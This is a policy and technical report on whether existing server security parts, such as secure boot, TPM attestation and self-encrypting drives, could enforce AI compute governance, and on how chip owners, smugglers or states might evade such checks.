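# Using existing server security hardware to enforce AI compute governance

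## The deployed server, its security parts and the governance tasks

Compute governance means regulating AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips it needs. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised processors, known as accelerators or AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for regulating AI through these chips. A big training run needs a building and a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect it. Governments can withhold chips from a buyer, and computation comes in countable units. Data and algorithms are much harder to detect, withhold or count.

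A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in or attached to computing hardware that reports on its use or limits it. Most proposals for such mechanisms assume new chips, but servers already in data centres contain start-up checks, encrypting drives, small management computers and signed firmware (low-level code that is stored in a device and runs before or beneath the operating system). According to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the features that governance would need. It is harder to establish whether those features would hold against an owner who wants to defeat them.

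### The installed stock and the time to replace it

The research institute Epoch AI publishes the most widely used count of AI chips. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) had shipped roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, about half of them Nvidia's. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, cites Epoch AI's more exact figure of 20.2 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the count covers delivered chips, including some that were not yet running, and does not deduct retired ones. Most of the underlying ranges span about a factor of two. The stock has grown since. The computing power sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 of Google's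 chips in the third quarter of 2026.

A new circuit can only go into a new chip, so a scheme that depends on a new circuit would not cover these millions of accelerators. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that this gap would last 3.7 to 7.9 years. The manufacturer would first need 1 to 4 years to change its designs. The new generation would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years from launch to displace the old one, based on Epoch AI's data. If a manufacturer began work in December 2026, the changeover would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

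The design period is less certain than the displacement period. Nvidia does not publish its engineering timetable, and Petrie and Aarne offer their range as a rough estimate. The displacement period assumes that the world keeps adding computing power at the recent pace. If growth slowed, old chips would matter for longer. CNAS estimated a similar total by a different method. It put development at 18 months to 4 years, and Ansari reports that the full study includes another 4 years for wide deployment, which makes 5.5 to 8 years in all.

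"Displace" also has a narrow meaning here, which is that older chips stop being useful for training the most advanced models. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, but chips remain in wide use for other work after that. Old hardware would therefore matter for longer than the 7.9 years under a rule aimed at smaller models, or at running models rather than training them.

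Firmware and software changes are the quickest to deploy, as Petrie and Aarne say, but they depend on whatever security the devices already have.

### Inside an eight-accelerator server

Nvidia's DGX H100 is a convenient example. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists it among the most common Nvidia configurations, and Dell, Supermicro and others build similar servers around the same eight-chip board.

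The eight accelerators do the arithmetic, and switch chips on their board let them exchange data directly. Two host processors, ordinary server chips from Intel, run the operating system and the Nvidia driver that sends jobs to the accelerators. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stores keys and boot measurements and signs reports of the measurements. A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer that can monitor and control the server even when the server is off. Solid-state drives hold the operating system and the working data. In many servers they are self-encrypting, which means each drive encrypts everything it stores with a key held inside it. Network cards connect the accelerators to those in other servers, because a large training run uses hundreds or thousands of machines.

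The BMC is already running when an operator presses the power button. The host processor starts from code fixed in the chip and loads the boot firmware, which starts the operating system from a drive. The driver then loads and passes firmware to the accelerators, and each accelerator checks that firmware itself before running it. From then on, whoever has administrator rights on the host decides what the accelerators compute.

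Several companies share responsibility for the code in this server. "Signing" here means approving code with a secret key so that the device can check that it is genuine.

| Part | Usual supplier | Who signs its firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Host processors | Intel or AMD | Intel or AMD for code inside the chip; usually the server maker for the boot firmware |
| TPM | Infineon, Nuvoton or STMicroelectronics | The TPM maker |
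| BMC | ASPEED for the chip, the server maker for the software | The server maker |
| Drives | Samsung, Micron, Kioxia or Solidigm | The drive maker |
| Network cards | Nvidia, Broadcom or Intel | The card maker |
| Accelerators | Nvidia | Nvidia |

Some models, especially older ones, do not enforce the signature. If a part does enforce it, a regulator needs the help of the company in the right-hand column to install new firmware. The accelerator matters most. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small general-purpose processor cores on each of its chips. Petrie and Aarne single out the core that communicates with the host's driver because it can access everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. New firmware for that core could in principle do a lot.

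Newer machines concentrate the signing further. Nvidia's NVL72 rack joins 72 accelerators into one system, and Nvidia makes the host processors in it too.

### Hashes, signatures and chains of trust

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The hash function SHA-256 turns any input, from one word to a large firmware image, into a 256-bit number. The same input always gives the same number, and changing a single bit of the input gives an unrelated one. If the function is sound, it is infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash.

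A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key. To sign a firmware image, the manufacturer computes its hash and combines that with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the image and the key, but cannot produce a valid signature for another image. A valid signature therefore shows who approved the code and that nobody has altered it since, though the code can still contain mistakes.

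The device needs a trustworthy copy of the public key and a trustworthy program to do the checking. Together these form the root of trust, which everyone has to assume works correctly because nothing earlier exists to check it. In a modern chip it is typically a small program in permanent memory together with a key, or the hash of a key, that the manufacturer burns into one-time fuses. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes a chain of trust that runs from an unchangeable hardware module up to the applications. The root checks the first piece of firmware, that firmware checks the next piece, and so on. Secure boot stops the start-up if a check fails, whereas measured boot only records the hash of each piece of code for someone to inspect later.

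Attestation lets a remote party check what code a device has loaded. The verifier sends the device a fresh random number. The device combines the number with its recorded hashes of the loaded code, signs the result with a private key that should never leave the hardware, and returns it. The verifier checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer, confirms that the random number is the one just sent, so that an old response can't be reused, and compares the hashes with a list of approved ones. Attestation depends on the private key staying secret, because anyone who extracts it from a chip can sign false reports as that chip without having the chip.

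Signatures do not normally expire, so an old firmware version with a publicly known security hole still has a valid signature. Rollback protection addresses this with a counter that only goes up. When the manufacturer fixes a serious flaw, the update advances the counter, and the device then rejects any version with a lower number. Without rollback protection, an owner who disliked a new restriction could reinstall older firmware that lacks it.

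### Three governance tasks

Proposals would use these parts for location verification, licensing and verifiable reports of training. The division into these three jobs follows *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which treats them as separate mechanisms.

Chip location matters mainly for export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China, but sellers lose track of chips after shipping them. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of all the computing power in the country. Location verification would estimate where a chip is from how quickly it answers a signed challenge.

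Stopping unauthorised use means making the hardware itself stop working, or slow down, for anyone without permission. The main proposal is offline licensing, in which the holder of an accelerator must supply a fresh signed licence to keep it running at full speed. The holder can load the licence from a memory stick, so the scheme needs no network link.

Verifying what was computed helps enforce rules about the computation itself. For example, the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ansari points out that neither the EU, the United States nor the United Kingdom has an independent technical means of checking the figures developers report. Attestation might provide one if the signed statement covers the training program and its data as well as the firmware.

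Succeeding at one governance task does not guarantee success at the others. A chip can be in the location its export licence specifies and still run a forbidden job, and a fully documented training run can take place on smuggled hardware.

All three also concern chips that somebody already knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten treat finding hidden chips as a separate problem, and expect it to be the first to become unmanageable as violations require less computing power. By their account, 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips can be traced to an owning company. Satellite images reveal most facilities with about 10,000 or more H100s if nobody is trying to hide them, but smaller ones blend in with ordinary buildings. Security parts inside a server help little with this search, because the holder of a hidden machine can keep it off any network that a regulator watches.

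### The owner as adversary

Engineers built these parts for the people who buy servers. If someone steals an encrypting drive, they can't read the data on it. Start-up checks keep a hacker from planting code beneath the operating system, where antivirus software would miss it. Bartock and colleagues wrote their guide for security engineers and the staff who run cloud services, and it focuses on attackers trying to break in from outside.

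In governance, the party to be held to a rule is instead the owner, who controls the building, has the administrator password and spare parts, and can take as long as needed. CNAS warns that commercial versions of these technologies are not typically meant to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Ansari reports that Nvidia's protections on the H100 aim to separate cloud customers who share a machine, and do not shield the chip from physical attack by the person holding it.

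Voltage glitching is one attack that physical access makes possible. The attacker replaces a device's firmware with a modified version that has no valid signature, then disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment when the chip checks the signature. On an unprotected chip, the check can wrongly succeed, and the unapproved code runs. A common defence is to repeat the check several times and look for inconsistent results, but designers must build this in before the chip leaves the factory.

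The hardware already restricts what its owner can do in one respect, though. The buyer of an H100 cannot run their own firmware on it, because the chip accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Nvidia's reasons for this had little to do with AI policy, but it is still the main opportunity to govern chips already in service.

How strong a mechanism has to be depends on who is trying to break it. Petrie and Aarne's standard is that the drawbacks of circumvention should outweigh the gains for most actors in most circumstances, and that balance differs for a company, a smuggler and a state.

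A company under domestic law wants to stay in business, so it cheats only if it expects not to be caught. It has to limit any scheme to a few trusted employees, since each one could become a whistleblower, and physical tampering has to be hard to spot or confined to a few machines that the company can report as lost. Petrie and Aarne note that dozens of employees took part in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, so the group can be larger than one might hope. Ansari expects such firms to look mostly for flaws in the logic, such as weak start-up checks. Companies of this kind own much of the installed base. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five large American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power.

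Tamper-evident design, which leaves a trace of interference for an inspector to find, is useless against a smuggler, who has already broken the law and expects no inspection. The smuggler cares about the cost per working chip, and an H100 sold for $34,000 at its release, which leaves room to spend money on defeating its protections. According to Ansari, well-resourced non-state groups can use commercially available tools to glitch a chip or infer its secret keys from its power consumption, though on selected devices rather than on an industrial scale.

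A state that secretly violates a treaty while pretending to comply may put hundreds of specialists to work on defeating the mechanism, but it risks being discovered by inspectors or foreign intelligence. Once it openly breaks its commitments, the only remaining obstacle is the engineering, and Petrie and Aarne imagine thousands of experts working on it. Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to alter thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a backdoor planted during design or manufacture. Petrie and Aarne, however, think a state that found a hardware weakness could develop a routine for disabling the mechanism in one accelerator after another, depending on the success rate, the equipment and the time each chip takes. The ability to repeat the attack matters most for licensing, where an evader needs many working chips. A firmware flaw would not require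 such a routine, since the same exploit would work on every chip running that version.

### Four questions for every case

Every signature check ultimately relies on a stored public key, and whoever holds the matching private key determines what the device accepts. If the owner can install a key, the check protects the owner but doesn't restrain them. If the manufacturer holds the private key, the check restrains the owner, but a government that relies on it depends on the manufacturer and on the country whose laws the manufacturer obeys.

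The owner can remove a server's drives and, on many servers, the TPM, which is a small plug-in card. The owner can also move the accelerators to another compatible server and leave the original TPM, BMC and drives behind. A restriction in any of those parts therefore binds only if the accelerator will not run without the original part, and accelerators ordinarily run without it.

Server security parts differ in how well they can observe or control the accelerator. A TPM records how the host started up, but that record contains nothing about the jobs that follow. Network cards are better placed because traffic between servers passes through them and they can read accelerator memory directly. This is one reason Petrie and Aarne consider them for their "flexHEG" designs, which would attach an auditable processor to an accelerator to check compliance. Readings from parts off the main data path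 are easier to falsify.

A security mechanism can report how a server is used or block unauthorized use. Petrie and Aarne note that software checks backed by attestation can show how someone used a machine, but cannot stop the owner from running other software without those checks. Reporting works only if someone can demand reports and punish failure to send them. That may be enough for a company that a regulator can reach, but a smuggler will just not send reports. Blocking works without anyone monitoring it, so a mistaken block or a stolen licensing key does more damage than a missing report.

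## Secure boot and measured boot on the server processor

On a server's host processor, secure boot can block unapproved code and measured boot can report which code started. Nearly all servers already have both, so a regulator could ask for either without requiring new hardware.

Servers with Intel or AMD processors use UEFI Secure Boot. UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface) is an industry standard for the firmware that starts a computer and hands control to the operating system. Secure Boot has been in the standard since 2006. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025), the company introduced it in Windows 8 to counter bootkits, which are malicious programs that load before the operating system.

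### The key stores and the start-up sequence

The firmware keeps four stores of certificates and hashes. A certificate is a public key with a signed statement of whose key it is. The US National Security Agency's manual *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) explains who may change each store.

| Store | Usual contents | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key (PK) | One certificate from the server maker | The holder of the matching private key |
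| Key exchange key (KEK) | Certificates from Microsoft and the server maker | The holder of the platform key |
| Allowed list (DB) | Certificates and hashes of code that may run | The holder of the platform key or any key exchange key |
| Forbidden list (DBX) | Certificates and hashes of code that must not run | The holder of the platform key or any key exchange key |

The allowed and forbidden lists decide what runs, while the platform key and key exchange keys only control who may edit those lists. A start-up then goes as follows:

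1. The firmware initialises the basic hardware and switches on Secure Boot's checks.
2. It loads drivers for storage, graphics and networking. A driver runs only if it matches the allowed list and does not match the forbidden one.
3. The firmware chooses a disk partition to start from and checks the boot loader there in the same way.
4. The boot loader checks the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, and starts it. From here on, software does the checking.

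AI servers mostly run Linux, which adds a step to secure boot. Microsoft signs a small boot loader called shim, which contains the public key of a Linux distributor such as Red Hat. Shim uses that key to check the software that loads next. It also accepts keys from a separate Machine Owner Key list, which the owner can add to from the machine's console.

The checks are not always complete. NSA notes that in a fast-boot mode the firmware may skip files that have not changed.

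### The owner's control over the keys

The owner of an ordinary server can turn off Secure Boot in the settings menu and can usually delete the platform key there too. Without a platform key, the machine is in setup mode, in which, as Bartock and colleagues explain, anyone can write a new one. Writing a new key ends setup mode and gives the key's holder control of the machine's Secure Boot configuration.

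Secure Boot's designers intended the system owner to control which code runs at start-up. The NSA describes the goal as limiting start-up code to what the owner trusts, and has advised organisations to replace the vendor's platform key with their own, using a different key for each device. Cloudflare's *Anchoring Trust* describes how the company, which runs a large network of servers, uses its own keys in place of Microsoft's.

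Large cloud companies want the same control over the other parts of a server. Kelly's *Hardware Secure Boot* is a specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares server designs, and its contributors include engineers from Google, Facebook and Intel. It requires that a buyer be able to take complete control of a device, and it bars manufacturers from keeping master unlock keys or backdoor keys. A mandatory key held by a regulator would be hard to reconcile with those rules. But the specification allows devices that require signatures from both the manufacturer and the customer, with neither able to override the other. A regulator could perhaps use that design, since a second signature would let it veto firmware but not install any by itself.

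### Keys fused into the hardware

The firmware that performs UEFI Secure Boot's checks is stored in a rewritable memory chip on the motherboard, so someone who replaces the firmware also replaces the checks. Intel and AMD both close this gap with a key that nobody can rewrite.

With Intel Boot Guard, the server maker permanently burns its public key and a policy into the silicon during manufacturing. At power-on, the processor authenticates a small module, which loads the first block of boot firmware into the processor's cache and checks it against the fused key. That block then checks the rest of the boot firmware. If the signature is wrong, the machine shuts down.

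AMD Platform Secure Boot uses a small security processor inside the main chip. The security processor's permanent start-up code checks AMD's boot loaders. The boot loaders check the server maker's signing key, which AMD has signed, and then the first part of the boot firmware. The main processor cores stay halted until every check passes.

AMD's version can permanently tie a processor to one vendor's boards. In 2018 reviewers at the hardware site ServeTheHome tried a low-end AMD server processor in a Dell machine, and afterwards it would not work in their other test systems. AMD later explained to the site that its processors leave the factory unlocked. When one starts in a board that has the feature enabled, the firmware sets one-time fuses, after which the processor works only in boards whose firmware uses the same signing key. ServeTheHome's *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD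 CPUs* reported the same practice at Lenovo. HPE first told the site that it used the feature too, then corrected itself. HPE fuses its key into its own management controller, so customers can still move their processors.

An operator can also set the fuses on machines it already has. Cloudflare did so on a few servers with a firmware update and a reboot. As a test, its engineers then reinstalled unsigned firmware, and the processor cores stayed locked. They recovered the servers by loading the signed version through the BMC, but the fuses could not be reset.

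An irreversible restriction on server processors already exists, and a firmware update can apply it after the sale. Many buyers did not know about it, judging by the reaction to ServeTheHome's coverage. The restriction does little for compute governance on its own, because it ties a processor to a signing key regardless of where the machine is or what it computes.

Checking firmware against a fused key gives the server maker a good deal of power. Dell could in principle ship firmware with no option to switch Secure Boot off or replace its keys, and the check would then stop the owner from replacing that firmware. On an AMD board, the owner could probably get around this by fitting a new processor, which has no fused key to enforce. Intel's Boot Guard may be harder to get around because, as a ServeTheHome reader pointed out, its fuses are in a chip soldered to the motherboard, though the owner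 could still buy a different server.

### Measured boot, quotes and sealing

In measured boot, each piece of start-up code hashes the next piece and sends the hash to the TPM before running it. The TPM keeps these measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot simply write a value into one of these registers. It can only extend the register, which means that the TPM computes

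`new PCR = SHA-256(old PCR ‖ hash of next component)`

where ‖ joins two values end to end. Suppose a register starts at zero and the server loads firmware A, boot loader B and kernel C. The final value is

`SHA-256(SHA-256(SHA-256(0 ‖ hash(A)) ‖ hash(B)) ‖ hash(C))`

Loading a different boot loader changes the final register value, and so does loading the same pieces in another order. Malicious code that starts late cannot erase the record of its own loading, because it cannot feasibly find an input that returns the register to the value a clean boot would produce. Only a restart clears the registers that record the start-up.

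Register 7 records the Secure Boot settings, including all four key stores. Secure Boot cannot report its own state, so an outsider could not learn these settings without the register. The NSA warns administrators not to assume that Secure Boot is on just because a machine uses TPM attestation, since each works without the other.

To read the registers from afar, a verifier asks for a quote. It sends a fresh random number, and the TPM returns

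`quote = Sign(TPM's private key; hash of selected PCRs, random number, restart count)`

The server sends the quote with a log of everything it loaded. The verifier repeats the extensions listed in the log, and if the result matches the signed values, the log agrees with what the TPM received. The log therefore needs no protection of its own. Ruiloba Portilla (2025) points out in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that secure boot, unlike attestation, needs no secret on the device.

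The TPM can also seal a secret, encrypting it so that the TPM will release it only when chosen registers hold chosen values. Microsoft's disk encryption, BitLocker, can use this to keep a disk locked if someone has tampered with the start-up process. Bartock and colleagues describe a remote version, in which a workload receives encryption keys only after the machine proves it is in an approved state.

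Measured boot depends on whatever takes the first measurement. Cloudflare points out that code does not pass through the TPM before it reaches the processor, so the TPM can only record the measurements that firmware sends it. Corrupt firmware could send hashes of the approved code while loading something else. Boot Guard helps because the processor authenticates a module, which then checks and measures the first block of firmware itself. When Cloudflare described its AMD deployment, there was not yet a way to confirm the state of the fuses remotely.

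### An approved system image and a moved accelerator board

A regulator could require every server with eight H100s to run an approved system image containing a fixed kernel, Nvidia's driver and a monitoring program that logs how hard the accelerators work. When the operator registered a server, the regulator would record the public key of its TPM. Once a day the regulator would send a random number, and the server would have a minute to reply with a quote and a log.

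If the reply passes, the regulator knows that a registered TPM signed it after the challenge went out, and that this TPM received the hashes of the approved firmware, boot loader and kernel in the right order. The restart count shows whether the machine has rebooted since the day before. If Boot Guard is active, the regulator can also be fairly confident that the hashes match the code that ran.

The quote does not cover everything that happens after start-up, such as an administrator loading another program an hour later. Linux can continue the measurements by hashing files as programs use them, and Keylime, an open-source tool that began at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, can check those measurements across many remote machines. This would catch an unapproved program, but not an approved training program that runs for ten times longer than the rules allow, because its file is unchanged.

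A larger gap is that the host's boot measurements don't cover the accelerators. Suppose the operator shuts the server down, moves the eight-accelerator board to an unregistered machine, and restarts the original host. The host loads the approved image, its TPM signs an accurate quote, and the regulator's check passes while the H100s run whatever the operator likes in the other machine. The operator doesn't need to break any cryptography. The restart count goes up, but this reveals little because servers often restart for maintenance. The eight chips cost about $272,000 at the H100's release price, so the price of a second host would do little to deter the operator.

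The regulator could improve the scheme by having the monitoring program list the accelerators it finds and have each one sign a challenge with its own key, which the H100 can do. The quote covers the software that makes the list, so the list is useful evidence provided nobody has altered the program while it runs. An operator who had moved the accelerator board would then have to return it before every check or explain why it was missing. Moving accelerators is also harder in newer systems, because Nvidia's NVL72 racks have them on the same board as the host processors.

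### Security failures since 2020

Secure Boot has failed several times, often because of code with a valid signature. In 2020 researchers disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB, the boot loader that most Linux systems use. It let an attacker run their own code at start-up even with Secure Boot on. The affected versions all had valid signatures, so vendors had to add them to the forbidden list, and some older machines did not have enough memory for the longer list.

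BlackLotus, a bootkit that came to light in 2023, caused the same problem on a larger scale. It could bypass Secure Boot on fully updated Windows 11 machines, and infected machines still showed Secure Boot as active and enforcing. NSA's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* traces the bypass to Windows boot loaders from before January 2022. Microsoft had released fixed versions but had not yet revoked the old ones. Again, many devices had too little memory to list every hash that needed blocking, so Microsoft had to build extra checks into the boot loader.

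PKfail was a manufacturing mistake in which some companies shipped machines with a platform key that a firmware supplier had meant only for testing. The private half of such keys had leaked, and anyone who had it could approve start-up code on those machines. The security firm Binarly, which disclosed the problem in July 2024, found test keys in several hundred device models.

More flaws have followed. In June 2025 Microsoft put 14 signed programs on the forbidden list after Binarly showed that one of them could be used to disable Secure Boot. In February 2026 AMD (2026) disclosed vulnerabilities in its EPYC server processors. One of them, with a severity score of 8.7 out of 10, could let a privileged attacker turn on a debugging interface inside the chip and compromise the data there. Server makers distribute AMD's fixes to owners as firmware updates.

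The number of known flaws will probably grow faster. @IT's *Outlookのゼロデイ修正に注意* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology site, reports that Microsoft's November 2026 update fixed 1,093 vulnerabilities, the third month in a row at around that level, and links this volume to Microsoft's use of AI to find them. Most are unrelated to start-up code, but there is no obvious reason why AI would not also find more flaws in firmware.

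Exploiting most of these boot flaws requires administrator rights or physical access. That hinders an outside hacker, but a server's owner already has both and can also decline the update that fixes a known flaw.

### The 2026 certificate expiry

Machines already in use had to change their trust keys in 2026 because almost every Windows-compatible machine relied on the same Microsoft certificates from 2011, which expired that year. The certificate used to sign changes to the allowed and forbidden lists expired on June 24, the one for third-party boot loaders, including Linux's shim, on June 27, and the one for the Windows boot loader on October 19.

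Microsoft began replacing Secure Boot certificates in 2024, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026). Nuno Costa of Microsoft described the work as one of the largest coordinated security maintenance efforts in the history of Windows devices, covering millions of device configurations (Help Net Security, *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices*, 2026).

 

Microsoft's certificate update was slow because of how the key stores are structured. Only the holder of the platform key, usually the machine's manufacturer, can authorise a new key exchange key. Microsoft therefore needed every manufacturer's cooperation, and some machines needed new firmware before they could accept the certificates.

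Updating Secure Boot certificates took more work on servers than on PCs. Microsoft's *Prepare your servers for Secure Boot certificate updates* says that Windows Server machines do not get the certificates through the automatic rollout, so administrators have to start the update by hand. Dell planned new firmware for three generations of its servers, including that of its main eight-H100 model. Cisco told customers that they had to update both the firmware and the operating system.

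The certificate rollout was unfinished when the deadline passed. In July 2026 Microsoft was blocking the update on some PCs with faulty firmware, and Pureinfotech's *Microsoft pauses Secure Boot certificate updates on some Windows 11 PCs* reported that some older, unsupported hardware may never receive it. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot certificates have expired* (2026) describes administrators whose machines kept prompting for BitLocker recovery keys. Microsoft attributed this to firmware problems on particular devices, but the episode shows that sealing can lock out the rightful user after a legitimate change to the boot state. The rollout was still going on in November, @IT reported.

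All this happened with 15 years' notice and almost everyone wanting it to succeed, so a regulator trying to install a key that owners dislike would have a harder time. But AI servers have fewer and more professional owners than PCs do, and five companies hold most of the computing power, so the Windows experience probably overstates the difficulty for accelerators in large data centres. It is a better guide to the accelerators scattered outside them.

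A regulator could not count on an expired certificate to stop an unlicensed machine. Microsoft says that machines without the new certificates still start and run normally after the old ones expire, although Cisco had warned of possible boot failures. Those machines stop receiving new protections for the start-up process, including additions to the forbidden list, so they will go on accepting boot loaders that turn out to be flawed later.

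Linington reports in *Microsoft documents Windows 11 27H2 with PQC UEFI Secure Boot* that Microsoft is already planning another replacement, which would make quantum-resistant Secure Boot signatures the default for new systems in its 2028 release cycle. The new signatures need more storage than many machines have. The plan would also let an existing key exchange key authorise its own successor, which would reduce dependence on manufacturers. If a regulator wanted server makers to add something to the boot chain, the addition would cost less during this redesign.

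### What a cooperative or hostile operator can be held to

A cooperative operator can prove that a particular server started approved firmware and an approved operating system, with Secure Boot on and the expected keys in place. It can also seal the keys that decrypt its model weights, so that a thief who starts the server with other software cannot use them. These features help with security but provide little evidence of how much training the accelerators did, unless the approved image also measures that and nobody tampers with it.

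A company that answers to regulators but is tempted to cheat is an intermediate case. It could move accelerators and leave the old hosts running to answer the daily challenges, but for a large training run it would have to do this with hundreds of servers, and the technicians who moved the boards would know. Inspectors could also open a sample of registered servers and check that the accelerators are there. The boot chain helps mainly because the company would have to falsely claim that the accelerators are still in their registered servers, which an inspection can disprove.

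A smuggler or an openly defiant state can switch Secure Boot off, ignore the attestation challenges, or plug the accelerators into another host. The key fused into the processor may remain in force, but it only restricts the processor's firmware, and the processor is easy to replace. A restriction has to be in the accelerator itself to bind an owner like this.

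## Self-encrypting drives

An owner can run a server without its boot checks but still needs data. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are usually stored on solid-state drives, and many of those drives can lock. A regulator who controlled the lock might be able to limit AI work without modifying the accelerator.

### The media key and the unlock key

A dedicated circuit in the drive uses a media encryption key (MEK) to encrypt data on its way to the storage chips and decrypt it on its way back, without slowing the drive down. The circuit works from the first day, even if nobody has set a password, but without one, anyone who plugs in the drive can read it.

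Setting a password adds a second key, the key encryption key (KEK). The drive derives the KEK from the password and stores the media key only in encrypted form:

`KEK = derive(password, salt)`
`stored value = Encrypt(KEK; MEK)`

The salt is a random number that makes passwords harder to guess in bulk. To unlock the drive, the host sends the password. The drive recomputes the KEK, uses it to recover the media key, and keeps the media key in working memory. When the power goes off, that copy disappears and the drive is locked again.

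All the data on the drive depends on one short media key, so changing the password is quick. Destroying the key, which engineers call cryptographic erasure, makes everything on the drive unreadable at once.

Most such drives follow standards from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. Its Opal standard, first released in 2009 and updated to version 2.30 in January 2025, covers PCs and the cheaper end of the business market. Opal lets an administrator divide a drive into ranges, each with its own media key, and choose which passwords open which range. The Enterprise standard, for data-centre storage systems, is similar, with a password for each section of the drive and another credential for erasing.

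Companies with thousands of drives use a key manager to handle the passwords. On HPE's current servers, the BMC can store the keys or fetch them each time the machine starts from a key server, such as those Thales and Utimaco sell. Lenovo offers the same choice on its storage systems.

Nvidia's AI servers have a simpler arrangement. According to Nvidia's *Managing Self-Encrypting Drives*, a software tool can generate a random password for each drive and store the passwords in a vault, which the TPM can hold. The drives lock when they lose power and unlock automatically after a restart. An administrator with the vault password can export every drive key to a file, and one command turns locking off. The tool can lock only the data drives, not the ones that hold the operating system.

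### The exact guarantee

If the manufacturer has implemented the drive's security correctly, nobody without the unlock key can read a drive that is switched off or removed from its server. This protects whoever holds the key, in practice the server's owner.

Drive encryption no longer protects the data once the drive unlocks, so any program with access to the files can read them. If a server's drives unlock automatically, a thief who takes the whole server can unlock them by turning it on, but still has to defeat the operating system's login or the TPM's sealing. Keeping the keys on a key server in another building prevents the drives from unlocking, since the stolen machine can no longer reach it.

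The drive also has no information about what the accelerators compute. It receives requests to read and write blocks of data, and a forbidden training run produces the same kind of requests as a permitted one.

### Meijer and van Gastel's tests

Buyers cannot easily tell whether a drive's unlock key protects its media key. *Self-encrypting deception* (Meijer and van Gastel, 2019) examined nine models from Crucial, Samsung and Sandisk, mostly by reverse-engineering their firmware. The companies behind these brands made roughly 60% of the solid-state drives sold between 2014 and 2018.

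| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Compromised | Crucial MX100, MX200 and MX300; Samsung T3 and T5 |
| Probably compromised | Sandisk X600 |
| Depends on the settings | Samsung 840 EVO and 850 EVO |
| Probably safe | Samsung 950 PRO |

The most common fault was that the password did not protect the media key. The MX100's firmware compared a hash of the password with a stored value and, if they matched, unlocked the drive with a key it could access without the password. The researchers connected a debugging device to the drive's circuit board, changed the comparison so that it always succeeded, and unlocked the drive with an arbitrary password. If the media key had been cryptographically tied to the password, skipping the comparison would have produced only unreadable data.

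The MX300 did have such a link, but its set-up routine also stored the key that protects the media keys in a series of spare password slots, under a password of all zeros. The X600 kept a similar spare copy in most configurations.

All the drives checked signatures on firmware updates, but this did not protect them. On the MX300, for example, the researchers rewrote start-up code in a separate memory chip and then installed their own firmware.

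Meijer and van Gastel put much of the blame on the standards. Opal requires drives to support many passwords and independent ranges, but manufacturers had no reference implementation to copy. The compliance tests checked only whether a drive responded correctly to commands, so a drive could pass even if its lock didn't protect the data.

These drives were made for PCs, and none were the data-centre models found in AI servers, so their failure rate is weak evidence about the drives in a DGX H100. However, the failures show that a drive can conform to Opal even if its encryption does not work.

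Crucial released new firmware for all its affected models, according to TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs*. Samsung released new firmware for the T3 and T5 but told EVO owners to use software encryption. Seagate's drives were not in the study, but the company told CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, that its Opal and Enterprise drives had certified protections against these attacks.

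The flaws also weakened Windows' BitLocker encryption, which by default relied on the drive's own encryption if the drive offered it. Microsoft's *Guidance for configuring BitLocker to enforce software encryption* describes how administrators could override this. According to the technology blog BornCity, an update of September 24, 2019 changed the default to software encryption for newly encrypted drives but left already encrypted drives unchanged.

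Official guidance and industry review took longer to catch up. The 2025 revision of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, which US agencies follow when they dispose of storage, added advice on how to establish trust in a vendor's erasure method. The same year, CHIPS Alliance (2025), an open-source hardware organisation, published the OCP L.O.C.K. specification. It moves key handling into a separate block whose design anyone can inspect, and the drive's ordinary firmware never has access to a media key. Products that use it are supposed to go through an outside security review. Google and Microsoft have committed to it for their storage.

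### A regulator with an unlock key

A regulator, or a vendor acting on its behalf, could run the key server and release unlock keys only to machines that prove they are compliant. Sealing a key to an approved boot state has a similar effect within a single server. The rest of this section is based on storage standards and vendor manuals rather than a published governance proposal.

On drives already in service, the host passes the password to the drive, so an owner who controls the host can record it the first time it arrives. After that, the owner can unlock the drive even if the regulator refuses to send the password again.

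Newer standards remove that problem. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Storage Feature Set* (2026) for multiparty authorization, published in April, lets a drive demand a key from each of several parties before it opens. The authors had cloud companies and their customers in mind. L.O.C.K. works along the same lines, and with a regulator as the extra party the calculation would be, in simplified form:

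`secret = derive(drive's own key, owner's key, regulator's key)`

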